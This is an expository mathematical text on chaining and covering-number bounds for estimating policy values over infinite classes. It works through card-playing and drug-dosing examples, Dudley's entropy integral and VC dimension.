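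## Infinite classes at one scale: Lipschitz processes and covering numbers

Before each hand, the card player could toss a biased coin and follow the 17-rule with probability $p$ and the 16-rule otherwise. Every $p$ between 0 and 1 gives a policy, so the class is infinite and the maximal inequality gives no finite bound. Yet the player is no more exposed to luck than with the two original rules. The value of a mixed policy is a weighted average of the two values, and the player can estimate it by the same weighted average of the two estimates. Its deviation is therefore

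$$X_p = (1-p)\,X_{16} + p\,X_{17},$$

which never exceeds the larger of $X_{16}$ and $X_{17}$. If both rules win half the time and each gets 100 hands, the expected supremum is still 0.028.

The maximal inequality fails here because its bound grows with the number of policies, even when their estimates have nearly the same error. The deviations at $p = 0.50$ and $p = 0.51$ differ by $(X_{17} - X_{16})/100$, and this difference is typically less than 0.001. If one estimate is too high by 0.03, the other is too high by about the same amount.

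In some infinite classes, some policy's estimated value will be far above its true value no matter how many times we run the simulator. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, propose a policy search method that draws a simulator's random numbers once and reuses them for every policy. They also construct a game in which this method fails. The game has infinitely many actions, and each of them wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability. The simulator draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and action $i$ loses if $u$ falls in a set $U_i$. The sets $U_1, U_2, \dots$ run through all finite unions of intervals that have rational endpoints and total length one half. After any finite number of runs, some set in the list contains none of the numbers drawn, so the corresponding action has won every time and has an estimated value of 1, although its true value is 0.

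The policies in this game are simple, since each one always takes the same action, so the difficulty comes from the simulator. If every action lost whenever $u \le 1/2$, the probabilities would stay the same, but all the estimates would be equal and the class would be no riskier than a single policy. A bound for an infinite class therefore needs some information about how the deviation changes from one policy to another.

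### Nets, covering numbers and packing numbers

Let $d(\pi, \pi')$ be a distance between policies that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. An *ε-net* is a set of policies such that every policy in $\Pi$ is within distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them. The *covering number* $N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest ε-net, and its logarithm is the *metric entropy*.

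For the mixed policies, take $d = |p - p'|$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the ten policies with $p = 0.05, 0.15, \dots, 0.95$ form a net. No smaller net exists, because each member covers an interval of length at most 0.1.

The members of a net may lie outside $\Pi$, as long as their deviations are defined. Vershynin requires them to lie inside $\Pi$, which makes little difference because the smallest $\varepsilon$-net inside $\Pi$ has at most $N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon/2)$ members.

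It is often easier to count policies that are far apart. An *ε-packing* is a set of policies in $\Pi$ in which any two are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, and the *packing number* $D(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)$ is the size of the largest one. The two counts are nearly interchangeable:

$$D(\Pi, d, 2\varepsilon) \;\le\; N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon) \;\le\; D(\Pi, d, \varepsilon).$$

The left inequality holds because two policies more than $2\varepsilon$ apart cannot both lie within $\varepsilon$ of the same net member, so an $\varepsilon$-net needs at least as many members as any $2\varepsilon$-packing. The right inequality holds because the largest $\varepsilon$-packing is itself an $\varepsilon$-net. If some policy were more than $\varepsilon$ from all its members, adding that policy would give a larger packing. For the mixed policies at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the three numbers are 10, 10 and 20.

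The second argument also gives a way to build a net. We pick any policy, then one more than $\varepsilon$ away from it, then one more than $\varepsilon$ away from both, and continue until every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of one already picked. This process must stop if the covering numbers are finite.

Metric entropy is also roughly the number of bits needed to specify any member of a class to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Vershynin shows that this number lies between $\log_2 N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)$ and $\log_2 N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon/2)$, rounded up.

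### The Lipschitz maximal inequality

The distance is useful only if close policies have close deviations. The deviations form a *Lipschitz process* if

$$|X_\pi - X_{\pi'}| \le C\, d(\pi, \pi') \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi',$$

where $C$ may depend on the data but not on the policies. The inequality has to hold on every data set, however unlucky. If in addition every $X_\pi$ is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy $\sigma^2$, then

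$$E \sup_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\Big\{ \varepsilon\, E[C] + \sigma\sqrt{2 \log N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)} \Big\}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Fix $\varepsilon$, choose a smallest ε-net, and let $\bar\pi$ be a member of the net within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi$. Then

$$X_\pi = (X_\pi - X_{\bar\pi}) + X_{\bar\pi} \;\le\; C\varepsilon + \max_{\pi' \in \text{net}} X_{\pi'}.$$

The right side no longer depends on $\pi$, so it also bounds the supremum. We then take expectations and apply the maximal inequality to the net, which is a finite class. This works for every $\varepsilon$, so we may use the one that gives the smallest bound.

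The first term bounds the error from replacing each policy with its representative, and the second bounds how large the maximum over the representatives can be by chance. A finer net makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Only the product of $C$ and the distance matters, so halving the unit of distance doubles every distance, halves $C$, and leaves the bound unchanged.

In *Lecture 18*, Roch and Lin (2021) prove the same inequality with an unspecified constant in place of the 2, because they measure tails by a norm that agrees with $\sigma$ only up to a constant factor.

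The inequality is exact for the card player's mixed policies, though Banerjee, who states it for policies, remarks that it is not sharp, which is true in general. Here $X_p - X_{p'} = (p - p')(X_{17} - X_{16})$, so $C = |X_{17} - X_{16}|$, which averages 0.056. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the single policy $p = 1/2$ is a net. The second term is then zero, because $\log 1 = 0$, and the first is $0.056/2 = 0.028$, the true expected supremum. A finer net gives a worse bound. With two policies, $p = 1/4$ and $p = 3/4$, the first term falls to 0.014, but the second rises to 0.059.

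### Policies with $k$ parameters

Many policy classes have a fixed number of adjustable parameters, for example the weights of a formula that turns a patient's measurements into a dose. Suppose $k$ parameters form a vector $\theta$ in the unit ball of $k$-dimensional space, and let $d$ be the ordinary Euclidean distance. For $0 < \varepsilon \le 1$,

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^k \;\le\; N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon) \;\le\; \Big(1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big)^k \;\le\; \Big(\frac{3}{\varepsilon}\Big)^k.$$

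The proof compares volumes. A ball of radius $r$ has $r^k$ times the volume of the unit ball. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the unit ball, their total volume is at least that of the unit ball, so $N\varepsilon^k \ge 1$, which gives the lower bound $N \ge \varepsilon^{-k}$.

For the upper bound, let $D$ be the size of a largest $\varepsilon$-packing. The balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around its members do not overlap, and all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \varepsilon/2$. Hence $D(\varepsilon/2)^k \le (1 + \varepsilon/2)^k$, which gives $D \le (1 + 2/\varepsilon)^k$. The covering number is at most $D$, so it satisfies the same bound.

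*Lecture 4* (Neykov and Akpinar, 2019) gives a version for other norms, so the argument also works if the distance is, say, the largest change in any single parameter. With ten parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the covering number lies between $10^{10}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{13}$. This wide gap has little effect on the bound on the supremum, which uses only the logarithms, 23 and 30.

Now suppose returns lie in $[0, 1]$, each estimate averages $n$ runs, and every policy faces the same random inputs. Suppose also that on any given run, changing the parameters by a distance $t$ changes the return by at most $Lt$. The estimated value then changes by at most $Lt$, and so does the true value, so the deviation changes by at most $2Lt$ and we can take $C = 2L$. With $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt n)$, the inequality gives

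$$E \sup_\theta X_\theta \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{k \log(3/\varepsilon)}{2n}}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(L\sqrt n)$, provided this is at most 1, turns the right side into

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{k \log(3L\sqrt n)}{2n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{k \log n / n}$ for fixed $L$. For ten parameters, $L = 10$ and 10,000 runs, the bound is 0.083.

The sensitivity $L$ appears only inside the logarithm, so increasing it a hundredfold, to $L = 1{,}000$, raises the bound only from 0.083 to 0.099. Ng and Jordan similarly find that when the simulated dynamics and rewards are Lipschitz and the dynamics are not too complex, the number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy is polynomial in the logarithm of the Lipschitz constants.

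Ten parameters stored at single precision take up 320 bits, and the maximal inequality for the resulting finite class gives a bound of 0.105. At double precision the bound rises to 0.149, although the extra digits have practically no effect on what the policies do. The covering bound doesn't depend on the precision.

The Lipschitz condition fails when a small change of parameter can make the return jump. For example, under the rule "treat the patient if severity exceeds $\theta$", moving $\theta$ past one patient in the sample switches that patient's treatment. This can change the estimated value by $1/n$ however small the move, so no constant $C$ satisfies the condition.

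For policies with two actions, Ng and Jordan use a different count, the *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of situations on which the class can produce every pattern of the two actions. The severity rule has VC dimension 1, because no threshold treats the milder of two patients and leaves the sicker one untreated. The number of runs needed is polynomial in the VC dimension and does not depend on how complicated the environment is.

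The covering bound does well in one parametric example where $C$ is random. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, and the estimated weights have a vector $g$ of independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that produces the vector of average features $\theta$ then has deviation $\langle g, \theta \rangle$. When $\theta$ ranges over the unit ball, the largest deviation is $\|g\|$, reached at $\theta = g/\|g\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|\langle g, \theta - \theta' \rangle| \le \|g\|\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$, so $C$ is also $\|g\|$.

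The quantity we want to bound now appears on both sides:

$$E\|g\| \;\le\; \varepsilon\, E\|g\| + \sigma\sqrt{2k \log(1 + 2/\varepsilon)}.$$

Solving for $E\|g\|$ and taking $\varepsilon = 0.15$ gives $E\|g\| \le 2.72\,\sigma\sqrt k$. The true value is slightly below $\sigma\sqrt k$, so the bound has the right order in every dimension. For ten features, the bound is $8.6\sigma$ and the true value is $3.1\sigma$. Roch and Wei (2021), in *Lecture 17*, describe the same coincidence for random matrices, where the length of $Au$, for a random matrix $A$ and a unit vector $u$, is Lipschitz in $u$ with a constant equal to the largest such length.

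### Smooth dosing policies

Some policy classes cannot be described by a fixed number of parameters. Suppose each patient has a severity $x$ in $[0, 1]$, and a policy is any function $f$ that assigns a dose $f(x)$ in $[0, 1]$ and is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that patients whose severities differ by $t$ receive doses that differ by at most $t$. A simulator takes a patient and a dose and returns a reward in $[0, 1]$, which for each patient is 1-Lipschitz in the dose. We draw $n$ patients at random, fix any random numbers the simulator needs for each, and estimate the value of every policy by its average reward on these patients. We need the simulator because a medical record contains only the outcome of the dose the patient received.

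This adapts van Handel's example on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a random sample is from the population it came from. His example has no simulator and the reward is $f(x)$, but the net and the style of calculation are the same.

The policies must also be smooth. Otherwise, a policy could give the best dose to each of the $n$ sampled patients and a harmful one to everybody else. Vershynin similarly notes that one sample cannot be used to estimate the integrals of all functions accurately, because some wiggle wildly between the sample points.

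Let the distance between two policies be the largest difference in dose, $\|f - g\|_\infty = \sup_x |f(x) - g(x)|$. Switching from $f$ to $g$ changes each patient's reward by at most this distance so, as in the parametric case, the estimated and true values each change by at most the same amount, and $C = 2$.

To build a net, we divide the severity axis into intervals of length $\varepsilon/2$ and the dose axis into cells of height $\varepsilon$. We replace $f$ by a staircase whose height on each severity interval is the midpoint of the cell that contains the value of $f$ at the interval's left end. Within an interval, $f$ moves by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and rounding to the midpoint adds at most another $\varepsilon/2$, so the staircase stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. The staircase has jumps, so it isn't 1-Lipschitz, but it is still a policy with a bounded reward, so we can use it in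 a net.

Next we count the staircases. The first step can have any of about $1/\varepsilon$ heights. From one step to the next, $f$ changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and rounding adds at most $\varepsilon$, so the height changes by at most $1.5\varepsilon$. Since heights change in multiples of $\varepsilon$, the staircase can only go down one cell, stay level or go up one cell. Thus

$$N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon) \;\le\; \lceil 1/\varepsilon \rceil\; 3^{\lceil 2/\varepsilon \rceil - 1},$$

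where $\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 12 billion staircases. If each of the 20 steps could have any of the ten heights, there would be $10^{20}$. The logarithm of the bound is roughly $(2 \log 3)/\varepsilon$, so the metric entropy is about $2.2/\varepsilon$. The entropy of a $k$-parameter class grows only like $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so at fine scales the smooth policies outnumber any class with a fixed number of parameters.

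With $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt n)$, the Lipschitz maximal inequality gives

$$E \sup_f X_f \;\lesssim\; 2\varepsilon + \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{4.4}{\varepsilon}} \;=\; 2\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{1.1}{n\varepsilon}}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ is there because $2.2/\varepsilon$ leaves out the small contribution of the first step and the rounding. Setting the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ to zero gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.41\,n^{-1/3}$. The second term is then twice the first, and the total is $6\varepsilon$, or about

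$$2.5\, n^{-1/3}.$$

| Patients $n$ | Standard deviation of one estimate, at most | Best $\varepsilon$ | Metric entropy, about | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.088 | 25 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 54 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 116 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0041 | 536 | 0.025 |

Halving this bound takes eight times as many patients, compared with four times for a finite class, because we use a finer net for a larger sample, and finer nets have more members. Allowing steeper policies also increases the bound. If the dose may change $L$ times as fast as the severity, the metric entropy grows by a factor of $L$ and the bound by a factor of $L^{1/3}$, so $L = 8$ doubles the bound.

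Using more measurements requires many more patients to reach the same bound. If the dose depends smoothly on $m$ measurements instead of one, the metric entropy is of order $\varepsilon^{-m}$. The same calculation gives a bound of order $n^{-1/(m+2)}$, so halving it takes $2^{m+2}$ times as many patients. With three measurements, that is 32 times as many.

### Worst-case and typical differences

The bound can be much larger than the expected supremum. In the simplest simulator, where the reward equals the dose, the expected supremum is about $0.31/\sqrt n$ if severities are uniform between 0 and 1. For 1,000 patients that is 0.01, while the bound is 0.25.

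A smaller net would not close this gap. Neykov and Akpinar give the metric entropy of such Lipschitz functions as of order $1/\varepsilon$ from below as well as from above. We can see the lower bound by constructing a packing. We start from the constant dose 1/2, divide the severity axis into intervals slightly longer than $2\varepsilon$, and add either an upward or a downward tent with slopes of 1 and −1 on each interval. Two policies with different tents on some interval are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart at the peak. There are about $2^{1/(2\varepsilon)}$ such policies, so the metric entropy is at least about $0.35/\varepsilon$. Even if a net this small existed, the bound would fall only from $2.5\,n^{-1/3}$ to about $1.3\,n^{-1/3}$.

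The loss comes from the first term. The constant 2 allows for a data set on which switching from $f$ to $g$ raises every sampled patient's reward by the full distance while lowering the population average by the same amount. The change is typically much smaller, because $X_f - X_g$ is an average of $n$ independent errors, one for each patient. Each error has a standard deviation of at most $\|f - g\|_\infty$, so their average has a standard deviation of at most $\|f - g\|_\infty/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 patients and two policies 0.041 apart, the worst case is 0.082 and the standard deviation is at most 0.0013, about 63 times smaller.

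In the example with uncertain weights, $C$ was as large as the supremum, so the first term, $\varepsilon C$, was small relative to the supremum. In the dosing example, $C$ stays at 2 while the supremum shrinks as $n$ grows. The net then has to be very fine to keep the first term small, which makes the second term large.

We can't replace the 2 with $1/\sqrt n$, which would make both terms of order $1/\sqrt n$ at any fixed $\varepsilon$, because a standard deviation describes one pair of policies and each representative stands for infinitely many. The first term has to cover the largest difference among all of them, which may be much larger than a typical one. Bounding that difference is the original problem with smaller variables, since we again have an infinite family of mean-zero errors, each with standard deviation at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. Chaining approximates this family by a finer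 net, and what is left over by a still finer one. This improves the rate for the dosing policies to $n^{-1/2}$.

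## Infinite classes at many scales: chaining and Dudley's entropy integral

*Chaining* avoids the worst-case allowance in the one-scale bound by using a sequence of increasingly fine nets. Each step from one net to the next has finitely many small differences, and the maximal inequality can bound the largest using their typical size.

The result is an integral of the square root of the metric entropy over all scales. It is named after Richard Dudley, whose 1967 paper on Gaussian processes introduced such integrals. Dudley credited Volker Strassen with the connection between entropy and the continuity of these processes, and later pointed out that V. N. Sudakov was the first to state and prove the bound on the expected supremum.

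### Sub-Gaussian processes

The deviations form a *sub-Gaussian process* for a distance $d$ if each has mean zero and

$$E\, e^{\lambda (X_\pi - X_{\pi'})} \le e^{\lambda^2 d(\pi,\pi')^2/2} \quad \text{for all } \pi, \pi' \text{ and every real } \lambda.$$

The distance between two policies now measures how noisy the difference between their deviations is. If the policies are at distance $d$, their deviations differ by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-t^2/(2d^2)}$. Large differences are therefore allowed if they are rare, whereas a Lipschitz process must satisfy its bound on every data set.

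For the dosing policies, switching from $f$ to $g$ changes each patient's reward by at most $\|f-g\|_\infty$ in either direction. By Hoeffding's lemma, this change has a sub-Gaussian deviation with $\sigma = \|f-g\|_\infty$, and averaging over $n$ independent patients divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt n$. We can therefore take

$$d(f,g) = \frac{\|f-g\|_\infty}{\sqrt n}.$$

It isn't enough to assume that each $X_\pi$ is sub-Gaussian with the same $\sigma$. That assumption implies only that the difference between any two deviations is sub-Gaussian with parameter $2\sigma$, however similar the policies are. All policies would then be at distance $2\sigma$ from each other, and an infinite class would have no finite net at any smaller scale.

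The condition on differences does not limit the individual deviations. Suppose a faulty instrument adds the same random offset, with mean zero and standard deviation 100, to every estimate. Each estimate is then useless on its own, but the differences between estimates are unchanged, so the player still chooses the same policy. The expected supremum is also unchanged, because the offset has mean zero.

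### The proof of Dudley's bound

Suppose first that $\Pi$ is finite. Choose $k_0$ so that $2^{-k_0}$ is at least the largest distance between two policies. Any single policy is then a net at this scale. For each $k > k_0$ let $\Pi_k$ be a smallest $2^{-k}$-net, and let $\pi_k$ be the member of $\Pi_k$ closest to $\pi$. At a fine enough scale $K$ the class is its own net, so $\pi_K = \pi$. Hence

$$X_\pi = X_{\pi_{k_0}} + \sum_{k=k_0+1}^{K} \big(X_{\pi_k} - X_{\pi_{k-1}}\big),$$

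because all the intermediate terms cancel. The differences in the sum are the *links* of a chain that leads from the starting policy to $\pi$. The starting policy is the same for every $\pi$ and its deviation has mean zero, so

$$E \sup_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \sum_{k > k_0} E \max_\pi \big(X_{\pi_k} - X_{\pi_{k-1}}\big).$$

Each term on the right is the maximum of a finite number of variables. Both ends of a link are close to $\pi$, so by the triangle inequality its length is at most $2^{-k} + 2^{-(k-1)} = 3 \cdot 2^{-k}$. There are at most $|\Pi_k|\,|\Pi_{k-1}| \le |\Pi_k|^2$ different links at level $k$. The maximal inequality then gives

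$$E \max_\pi \big(X_{\pi_k} - X_{\pi_{k-1}}\big) \;\le\; 3 \cdot 2^{-k} \sqrt{2 \log |\Pi_k|^2} \;=\; 6 \cdot 2^{-k}\sqrt{\log N(\Pi, d, 2^{-k})}.$$

Summing over $k$ gives the bound as a sum. To turn it into an integral, write $2^{-k}$ as twice the length of the interval from $2^{-k-1}$ to $2^{-k}$. On this interval the covering number is at least $N(\Pi, d, 2^{-k})$, since finer nets are larger. Therefore

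$$E \sup_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; 6 \sum_k 2^{-k}\sqrt{\log N(\Pi, d, 2^{-k})} \;\le\; 12 \int_0^\infty \sqrt{\log N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)}\; d\varepsilon.$$

The integral stops at the diameter of the class because, at larger scales, a single policy covers the whole class and the logarithm of the covering number is zero. For an infinite class, van Handel applies the bound to larger and larger finite subsets and takes the limit, which requires a mild condition called separability.

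The sum can be finite even though the nets grow without limit, because the links get shorter and their number enters only through the square root of its logarithm. For the dosing policies, halving the scale doubles the metric entropy. The square root of the entropy then grows by a factor of 1.41 while the links halve in length, so each level contributes 0.71 times as much as the one before.

The same argument works for increments with other tails. If $\log E e^{\lambda(X_\pi - X_{\pi'})/d(\pi,\pi')} \le \psi(\lambda)$, the general form of the maximal inequality applies to each link, and the integrand becomes $\psi^{*-1}(2\log N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon))$, up to a constant factor.

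### The dosing policies again

With the staircase net, the dosing policies have a metric entropy of about $2.2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a difference in dose. The constant dose 1/2 is within 1/2 of every policy, so the integral stops there:

$$E \sup_f X_f \;\lesssim\; \frac{12}{\sqrt n} \int_0^{1/2} \sqrt{\frac{2.2}{\varepsilon}}\; d\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{25}{\sqrt n}.$$

The rate has improved from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-1/2}$, which is the rate for a single policy. No bound can have a better rate. If the reward equals the dose, the policies $f$ and $1-f$ have opposite deviations, and the larger of the two is $|X_f|$, which is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$.

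However, the constant is about ten times larger. The one-scale bound is $2.46\,n^{-1/3}$ before rounding, so the two bounds are equal when $n^{1/6} = 25.2/2.46 \approx 10.2$, or at about 1.15 million patients. Below that number, the one-scale bound is smaller. With fewer than 630 patients, Dudley's bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible deviation.

Most of this disadvantage comes from how we did the calculation. Replacing the sum with an integral makes the bound about 1.7 times larger here. If we keep the sum, the bound is about $15/\sqrt n$ and the crossing moves to 56,000 patients.

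The choice of representatives also affects the constants. Duchi (2021), in *Sub-Gaussian Processes and Chaining*, gives each member of a net one fixed parent in the next coarser net. A link is then determined by its finer end, so there are only $|\Pi_k|$ links at level $k$, and each has length at most $2 \cdot 2^{-k}$. This reduces the factor 6 in the sum to $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$, and the 12 in front of the integral to $4\sqrt2 \approx 5.7$. The argument needs nets that lie inside the class, and the staircases do not lie inside it.

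A better net for the dosing policies lies inside the class. We divide the severity axis into intervals of length $\varepsilon$ and use zigzag curves that rise or fall with slope 1 on each interval. To approximate a policy $f$, we start a curve within $\varepsilon$ of it. On each interval, the curve rises if $f$ ends the interval at or above the curve's height at the start, and falls otherwise. This keeps the curve within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. If it leaves the range from 0 to 1, we cut it off at the boundary, which can only bring it closer to $f$. There are two choices per interval, so the metric entropy is about $(\log 2)/\varepsilon = 0.69/\varepsilon$, less than a third of the figure for staircases.

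With the zigzag net, fixed parents and the sum, chaining gives a bound of about $4.4/\sqrt n$. The zigzag net also lowers the one-scale bound, but only to about $1.7\,n^{-1/3}$, and chaining now gives the smaller bound above about 230 patients.

| Patients | One scale, staircases | Chaining with constant 12, staircases | One scale, zigzags | Chaining with fixed parents, zigzags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
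| 100 | 0.53 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.0044 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.00044 |

The crossing point therefore depends heavily on constants that textbooks usually leave unspecified. Even the best of these bounds is about 14 times the true expected supremum in the simplest simulator, where the reward equals the dose and severities are uniform.

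### Stopping at a smallest scale

If the dose depends smoothly on three measurements, the metric entropy is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Its square root grows like $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ near zero, so the entropy integral is infinite, although the supremum never exceeds 1. We can avoid this by stopping the chain at a smallest scale $\delta$ and using the Lipschitz condition for the rest. If the process is both sub-Gaussian and Lipschitz with random constant $C$, van Handel's version is

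$$E \sup_\pi X_\pi \;\le\; \inf_{\delta > 0}\Big\{ 2\delta\, E[C] + 12 \int_\delta^\infty \sqrt{\log N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)}\; d\varepsilon \Big\}.$$

To prove it, choose the scales so that the finest net has scale $2\delta$. The last representative is then within $2\delta$ of the policy, so the remaining error is at most $2\delta C$. The links are bounded as before. For dosing policies, measuring scales as differences in dose, this becomes

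$$4\eta + \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\eta^{1/2} \sqrt{\log N(\Pi, \|\cdot\|_\infty, \varepsilon)}\; d\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the metric entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-p}$. For $p < 2$ the integral converges, and setting $\eta = 0$ gives the rate $n^{-1/2}$. For $p = 2$ the integral grows like $\log(1/\eta)$, and setting $\eta = n^{-1/2}$ gives $n^{-1/2}\log n$. For $p > 2$ the second term is of order $n^{-1/2}\eta^{1-p/2}$, which equals $\eta$ at $\eta = n^{-1/p}$. With one scale, the two terms are of order $\eta$ and $\sqrt{\eta^{-p}/n}$, so they balance at $\eta = n^{-1/(p+2)}$.

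| Metric entropy, up to a constant | Example | One scale | Chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ | dose depends on one measurement, and its slope is also Lipschitz | $n^{-2/5}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | Lipschitz dose, one measurement | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Lipschitz dose, two measurements | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}\log n$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | Lipschitz dose, three measurements | $n^{-1/5}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
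| $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p < 2$ | | $n^{-1/(p+2)}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p > 2$ | | $n^{-1/(p+2)}$ | $n^{-1/p}$ |

With three measurements, halving the bound takes eight times as many patients, compared with 32 times as many for a bound that uses only one scale. For $p > 2$, the fine scales contribute most of the integral, and the bound shrinks more slowly with the number of patients than it does for a single policy.

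Chaining can also serve as an algorithm. Gaillard and Gerchinovitz (2015), in *A Chaining Algorithm for Online Nonparametric Regression*, consider a forecaster who predicts a number in each of $T$ rounds and incurs a loss equal to the squared error. Regret here means the total excess loss over the best function in a class. The obvious method averages the members of one net, with more weight on those that have predicted well. For $p < 2$ this gives a regret of order $T^{p/(p+1)}$. Their algorithm averages over a coarse net in this way and separately learns weights for the links at finer scales. The links are numerous but small, so mistakes about them add little to the loss, and the regret falls to order $T^{p/(p+2)}$. For $p = 1$ the order drops from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{1/3}$. The exponents differ from those in the table because squared loss is easier to learn from.

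### A tail version

Chaining also limits how bad a single data set can be. In the form that Vershynin gives, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-u^2}$ any two deviations in the class differ by at most

$$C\Big(\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\log N(\Pi, d, \varepsilon)}\; d\varepsilon + u \cdot \mathrm{diam}(\Pi)\Big),$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\mathrm{diam}(\Pi)$ is the largest distance between two policies. The proof applies the tail version of the maximal inequality to the links at each level. All levels have to behave at once, so the finer ones get a slightly larger allowance relative to their length. The probabilities of failure then have a finite sum, and because the links shrink geometrically, the allowances add up to a multiple of the diameter.

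For bounded returns there is a sharper tool that has explicit constants. If rewards lie in $[0, 1]$, replacing one patient changes every estimated value by at most $1/n$, so it changes the supremum by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound from averages to such functions of independent data, then gives

$$P\big(\sup_\pi X_\pi \ge E \sup_\pi X_\pi + t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

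With 10,000 patients, the supremum is at most 0.012 above its mean with 95% probability, however large the class, so chaining is needed only to bound the mean. As van Handel notes, the chaining tail bound is weaker because it measures deviations from an upper bound on the mean, but it requires only sub-Gaussian differences.

### Classes with $k$ parameters

For a class with $k$ parameters in the unit ball, the one-scale bound is of order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$. Chaining removes the $\log n$. If changing the parameters by $t$ changes the return by at most $Lt$, the distance is $L\|\theta - \theta'\|/\sqrt n$. The metric entropy is at most $k\log(3/\varepsilon)$, and the integral of $\sqrt{\log(3/\varepsilon)}$ from 0 to 1 is 1.42. Dudley's bound is therefore

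$$E \sup_\theta X_\theta \;\le\; 17\, L \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Duchi obtains the same order. But for ten parameters, $L = 10$ and 10,000 runs, this bound is 5.4, while the single-scale bound was 0.083. This bound is larger because the longest links, at the top of the chain, allow for returns that differ by as much as 10, although all returns lie between 0 and 1.

We can avoid this by starting the chain from a net instead of a single policy. The net is fine enough that moving from any policy to the nearest member changes the return by at most 0.02. It has at most $1{,}500^k$ members. Each deviation has $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the maximal inequality bounds the maximum deviation over the net by $1.91\sqrt{k/n}$. With fixed parents, all the links below this net add only $0.17\sqrt{k/n}$. The total bound is $2.1\sqrt{k/n}$ for every $n$.

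At 10,000 runs this is 0.066, compared with 0.073 for one scale with the best choice of $\varepsilon$. At a million runs it is 0.0066, compared with 0.0081. The logarithm of $n$ is gone, but a logarithm of $L$ remains because a more sensitive class needs a larger starting net. In practice the improvement is modest because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows slowly.

### Two-action policies and VC dimension

The policy "treat the patient if severity exceeds $\theta$" is not Lipschitz in $\theta$. Two such rules disagree on patients whose severity lies between their thresholds, however close the thresholds are, so the largest difference between the rules is not a useful distance. For classes with two actions, the usual measure of size is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $v$, the size of the largest set of situations on which the class can produce every pattern of actions.

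The threshold rules have $v = 1$. Rules of the form "treat if severity is between $a$ and $b$" have $v = 2$. They can produce all four patterns on two patients, but on three patients they cannot treat the mildest and the sickest without also treating the one in between. Rules that treat everyone on one side of a straight line in a plot of two measurements have $v = 3$, and the corresponding rules for $m$ measurements have $v = m + 1$. The VC dimension is often close to the number of parameters, but Vershynin warns that this is only a rule of thumb.

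A natural distance between two rules is based on the share of patients whom they treat differently. If this share is tiny, the deviations usually differ very little. But the reward of a single patient can still change by 1, and the resulting variance proxy is much larger than the variance. To get around this, one uses *symmetrisation*. Let $R_i(f)$ be the reward of patient $i$ under policy $f$, and let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be independent fair signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Then

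$$E \sup_f X_f \;\le\; 2\, E \sup_f \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n s_i R_i(f).$$

The expectation on the right is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its rewards can match random signs. To prove the bound, we introduce a second sample of $n$ patients and replace the true value with the average over that sample. Swapping patient $i$ between the samples changes the sign of one term but not the distribution, so we may insert random signs. Separating the two samples gives the factor of two.

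Once we fix the patients, only the signs are random. By Hoeffding's lemma, the signed averages then form a sub-Gaussian process. The distance between two rules in this process is at most $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the share of sampled patients whom the two rules treat differently.

The simplest next step is to count patterns. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension $v$ produces at most $(en/v)^v$ patterns on $n \ge v$ patients. Thresholds produce $n+1$ patterns, so for 100 patients they produce 101 of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns. The maximal inequality then gives a bound of order $\sqrt{v\log(en/v)/n}$.

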